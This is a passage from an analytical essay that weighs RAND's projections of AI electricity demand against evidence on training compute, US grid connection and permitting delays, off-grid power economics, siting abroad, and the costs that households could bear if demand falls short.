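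The best recent evidence on training comes from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks, as backslashN notes on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

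A run of 10^26 operations would need only a small part of the computing power at the sites that now exist. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At the 33% utilization IFP reported for GPT-4, finishing the run in 100 days would take about 35,000 H100s. They would need about 60 MW including cooling, or about 40 MW at the efficiency OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025. New Carlisle could do more than 20 such runs at once.

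The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, was larger still. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 operations, which on the same assumptions would take about 300 MW of H100s for 100 days, or 150 MW for 200 days. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models, so there may be other exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. He guessed that the company's next model, which will be larger and whose training it has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, that run would need nearly 600 MW for 100 days. The number is one commenter's guess, but it suggests that a gigawatt run by 2028 is still possible.

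Kaplan's disclosure weakens RAND's training-compute extrapolation. If public estimates have been too high by the same factor every year, only the level is wrong, not the growth rate. Halving the level would delay any given power figure by 8 months at growth of 2.8x a year, or 11 months at 2.2x. If the overestimates have grown as companies disclosed less, the growth rate is also too high, and that error compounds until 2030. One company's statement isn't enough to show which is true. Other developers' models may also have used more compute than Anthropic's, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

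The second problem is that developers may not need to extend the trend. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms. If models can keep improving without much larger training runs, developers have less reason to build an 8 GW cluster for a single run. They could still use the better algorithms in larger runs to get even stronger models. The 8 GW figure depends on them doing so, and the evidence that they will is weaker than it was in January 2025.

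### What the rest of the chips do

Smaller training runs have not reduced the industry's demand for chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending has been growing 4x a year. A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would take only about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025.

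Most of the remainder goes to serving users and to research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to run its products and half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

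The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, their final training runs took less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, by a rough estimate. Total demand for power therefore depends much more on how many people and companies use AI, and on how much research developers do, than on the size of the largest training run. RAND's projection of 327 GW could still prove right even if no one ever trains a model with 8 GW.

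## The case for US action on power supply

"AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth" argues from its projections that the United States should make it easier to supply data centers with power. AI companies need a lot of power soon, but slow permits and grid connections hold up the US supply, so companies may build data centers abroad. The United States would then lose part of its lead in computing power, and foreign attackers would find it easier to steal AI technology.

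The United States would need more power for AI even if the 327 GW projection is too high. In 2025 Anthropic, which has an interest in fast construction, expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. EPRI's much lower forecast still puts US AI power demand above 50 GW by 2030. The later steps of the argument are less certain.

### Connections, lines and permits

The report's key findings, which TweakTown reprinted, name four obstacles:

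- Grid connection requests take four to seven years in regions such as Virginia, partly because there is too little generation.
- Transmission lines need permits from several states and often meet local opposition.
- Data centers struggle to get state and local permits, particularly for backup generators, and to complete environmental assessments.
- Environmental commitments and regulations rule out some readily available power, so companies rely on renewables that are harder to scale.

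There is good evidence for the long waits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the utility in Northern Virginia quotes more than seven years to connect a data center that needs over 100 MW. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* says a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build and four to five years to connect, while transmission often takes seven to twelve years to build. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) notes that the TransWest Express, a 732-mile line from Wyoming to the Southwest, took over 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. China completed a 1,287-mile line with more than twice the capacity in under three years.

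Simpler permits wouldn't remove all of the delay, because equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the wait for transformers has grown from 24–30 months to four or five years. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of a shortage of power hardware. Equipment isn't among the four obstacles, but RAND later studied it in *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026).

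Epoch AI found that some developers can nevertheless build a gigawatt site in two years or less. It uses satellite images and permits to date the start of construction, then estimates when the facility's total power first reaches 1 GW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a US data center takes about three years from breaking ground, according to rokosbas in *The Real AI Bottleneck*.

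Short construction times are compatible with long waits for a grid connection. Epoch AI measures construction time from when crews clear the land, so its figure leaves out any years a developer spent waiting for power beforehand. It also covers a selected group of large projects and excludes those that never found a power supply. The finding shows that a well-placed company can build fast, but it doesn't establish that the typical applicant in Virginia can do the same.

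### Why companies pay for speed

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The best reason to agree is that electricity costs very little compared with the value of the computing it makes possible, so a company can afford to pay more for power that arrives sooner.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compare the extra cost of off-grid power with the value of opening a data center sooner. They value an hour of H100 use at $2.40, the market rental price. In their model, the chip and its share of the server and cooling use about 1 kWh in that hour. Grid electricity in Houston costs 5.5 cents per kWh, while an off-grid solar and battery system in West Texas costs 27 cents. For a data center with 100,000 chips, the off-grid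 system adds roughly $190 million a year to the power bill, but opening a year earlier provides $2.1 billion worth of computing.

Newkirk and colleagues compare three sources of power. Solar with batteries takes two years to build, a gas plant about four (including the wait for a turbine), and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. The grid is usually cheapest per kWh, but once they count the computing lost to delay, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of US locations, provided the site runs on direct current and so avoids some conversion equipment. If gas plants take only three years, solar with batteries is cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%.

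The $2.40 rental price probably overstates the cost of delay, because part of it pays for the chip itself, and a developer who expects a long wait can buy the chips later or install them elsewhere. The conclusion has some room for error, since solar beats the grid in the median location as long as an hour of chip time is worth more than $1.61. The estimates of grid waits are less reliable, because Newkirk and colleagues take them from the queue for new power plants, not the one for data centers.

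Companies do pay more to get power sooner. At its site in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI rented portable gas generators because the grid connection would take too long, although CSIS notes that they cost far more to run than a large power plant. But on-site gas can now be slow too. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, so a company that didn't order early may gain little by leaving the grid.

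Data centers could also make better use of the existing grid. CFR describes an arrangement in which they would cut their power draw by 25% on average, for two hours at a time. They would do this when demand is close to its peak, for fewer than 200 hours a year, or about 2% of the time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) likewise argues that the country has enough electricity and that the problem is delivering it.

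So far, power shortages look more like a source of extra cost and delay than a hard limit. The worldwide AI data center build-out kept pace with RAND's projection through 2026, which would have been difficult if US power supply had strictly limited it. The case for a real shortage is stronger for 2028 to 2030, when the projection requires much larger additions of capacity each year.

### From planned projects to dependable capacity

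In March 2025, RAND's *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) advised the White House on the most urgent ways to increase energy capacity. All three of the original report's authors co-wrote it. Other RAND researchers then estimated how much capacity the United States could add by 2030.

Developers plan to build 151 GW of power plants on the grid and 149 GW behind the meter, meaning on the customer's own site. RAND's adjustments reduce these figures to 33 GW and 49 GW. The total is about 82 GW, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) supports the 33 GW grid figure. It estimates that another 26 GW would bring net available capacity to about 58 GW, which implies a starting point of 32 GW.

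Planned capacity overstates how much supply will grow, partly because most projects never open. Of the capacity that applied for a US grid connection between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%, according to Berkeley Lab data reported by Quartz (2026). Some new plants also only replace old ones that close.

The last adjustment is for reliability. A plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output, but grid planners count only what they can expect from it when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, counts 95% of nameplate capacity for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar, according to CSIS. Replacing 1 GW of coal therefore takes about 1.1 GW of gas or 6.5 GW of solar. US nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but capacity counted this way has stagnated and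 may have fallen.

This also explains why the consulting firm ICF expects 445 GW of new capacity by 2030, mostly solar and storage, yet no spare capacity for growth in PJM or ERCOT (the Texas grid) after 2027 (Howland 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*).

On RAND's path to 327 GW, US data centers would need to add about 150 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030 if the country hosts half the total. The 82 GW would cover little more than half of that. It would nominally meet EPRI's forecast, but other customers will take some of it, and it is unevenly distributed. TechRepublic reports that most of the grid additions are in Texas and that some regions could lose capacity. However, RAND assumes that data centers never reduce their draw, and the kind of flexibility CFR describes would let the same supply support more of them.

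RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much more capacity reforms could unlock by 2030:

| Area of reform | Potential capacity |
|---|---|
| Permits for energy projects | 16–54 GW |
| Grid connections for power plants | 65–130 GW |
| Use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW or slightly more |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

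The total is the sum of the rows, so it is less reliable than the rows. RAND warns that faster permits achieve little if projects then wait in the connection queue, so 92 GW isn't a safe minimum. A project delayed by both permitting and the queue could also count twice. More than a third of the 297 GW comes from backup and on-site generators, many of which would help only in emergencies, such as getting the grid through a peak, and can't supply a data center all year.

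The breakdown also shifts the emphasis from permits to grid connections, which now appear to offer larger gains. The original report suggested simplifying permits for power generation, transmission and data centers. The largest gains from grid connections come from using existing ones, for example by adding batteries or solar at a power plant that doesn't use its full allowance. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain et al., 2025) also favors existing assets, because little new grid infrastructure can open before 2030. Its most feasible single site, the Rockport power plant in Indiana, could provide an estimated 4.2 GW. Delaying half of all scheduled plant retirements would keep another 22 GW available, by RAND's 2025 estimate, but would do some harm to health and the environment.

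### Moving abroad

RAND reports in its key findings that US companies are "exploring expansion" in countries with more power and faster permits. This is a weaker claim than saying companies have left because of a power shortage. The US share of AI computing is three-quarters in the 2025 supercomputer dataset and half in EPRI's forecast, but these figures don't show a decline because EPRI assumed its figure.

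Companies that can't get power in Virginia have often gone to other states. CSIS found that data-center capacity was set to more than double in 29 states. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had none, attracted projects of several gigawatts. Most foreign countries would also struggle to take over much of the industry. The 30 GW that AI chips needed worldwide at the end of 2025 equals about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

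The Gulf states are a more plausible destination. Kalra and colleagues argue that Gulf governments, like China's, can fund and build projects that serve a national goal even when the market wouldn't. But Stargate's site in the United Arab Emirates looks like an addition to its seven American sites rather than a replacement.

A company might have reasons to build in the Gulf even if power were plentiful in the US. Lissner (2026) describes spreading American chips, software and cloud infrastructure abroad as one of Washington's aims, and Gulf investors help pay for AI. A company that gave up a US site for lack of power and built the same capacity overseas would be better evidence for RAND's argument.

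### Compute and security

RAND is concerned about competition because countries with more compute can use AI on a larger scale, with possible economic and military benefits. If American companies moved data centers abroad, how much the United States would lose depends on who controls them. An American company's data center in the Gulf still serves that company, though the host government gains influence over it. Competition from China is a separate issue because China can build power for its own AI companies whether or not American companies move abroad.

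As AI models become more capable and valuable, the data centers that hold them will attract more sophisticated cyberattacks. RAND expects this security risk to be much higher abroad, where US oversight is limited. IFP adds that US intelligence agencies have unusual resources and expertise, and can respond to attacks on assets inside the country.

A data center's location plausibly matters for threats that need physical access or the help of a host government. Its effect on remote attacks is less clear, since they can reach a data center in Texas as well as one in Abu Dhabi. A poorly protected American site could be easier to steal from than a well-protected foreign one. RAND's key findings don't include an estimate of how much location adds to the risk, or of how much of that difference strict security rules for foreign sites could remove.

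War is another danger abroad. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing but could slow data-center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Faster permitting was already federal policy when RAND published its report. In *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), the outgoing Biden White House warned that environmental reviews and state and local permits could take years, and called for a faster process. It had set up a task force on AI data centers in September 2024.

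The Trump administration issued an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits, which put part of RAND's advice into effect. But rokosbas notes that such an order has little power over connection queues and local land-use disputes. It also has little power over the state approvals that hold up transmission lines and the local permits for backup generators. Anthropic had argued that the executive branch could enable the build-out without new powers from Congress, which seems too optimistic given these obstacles.

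The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, has partial authority over grid connections. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes two FERC efforts to streamline connections and transmission: Order 2023, which predates the RAND report, and a newer proceeding called RM26-4. It predicts that both will take years to have an effect. In June 2026 RAND still listed slow permits and connections among the main barriers, so its suggestions were more federal aims than finished reforms.

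### Who pays if demand falls short

Building power plants for AI demand that never arrives would be expensive. Moody's estimates that US data centers will need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, costing $110 billion, according to The Straits Times' *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). More than 30 GW would come from natural gas. Sattler (2026), in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, warns that many data-center proposals are confidential and speculative, so households could pay for unneeded fossil-fuel plants.

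Household electricity bills can rise even before a data center opens. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that utilities in some regions pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so a high forecast raises bills immediately. In other regions, utilities pay only for the electricity delivered. Bills can also rise when the demand is real. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislative study that found data-center growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

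Supporters of new construction can reply that other customers will use the power. Energy Central's *The Cost of Misforecasting* reports that RAND attributes nearly 75% of expected growth in electricity demand to sources other than AI, such as electric vehicles, heat pumps and new factories. Old plants will also need replacing. CSIS found that 70% of US coal capacity is at least 40 years old. Building too little also raises the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

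The reply works better for the country than for any one plant. A gas plant beside an abandoned data center in Louisiana can't easily serve new factories in Ohio, and local customers may have to pay for it for years before other demand appears. Households face less risk when data centers pay for the capacity they reserve or build their own plants. Reforms that let new power plants share existing grid connections are easier to justify than new gas plants, because they would be useful even if AI needs far less power than RAND projected.
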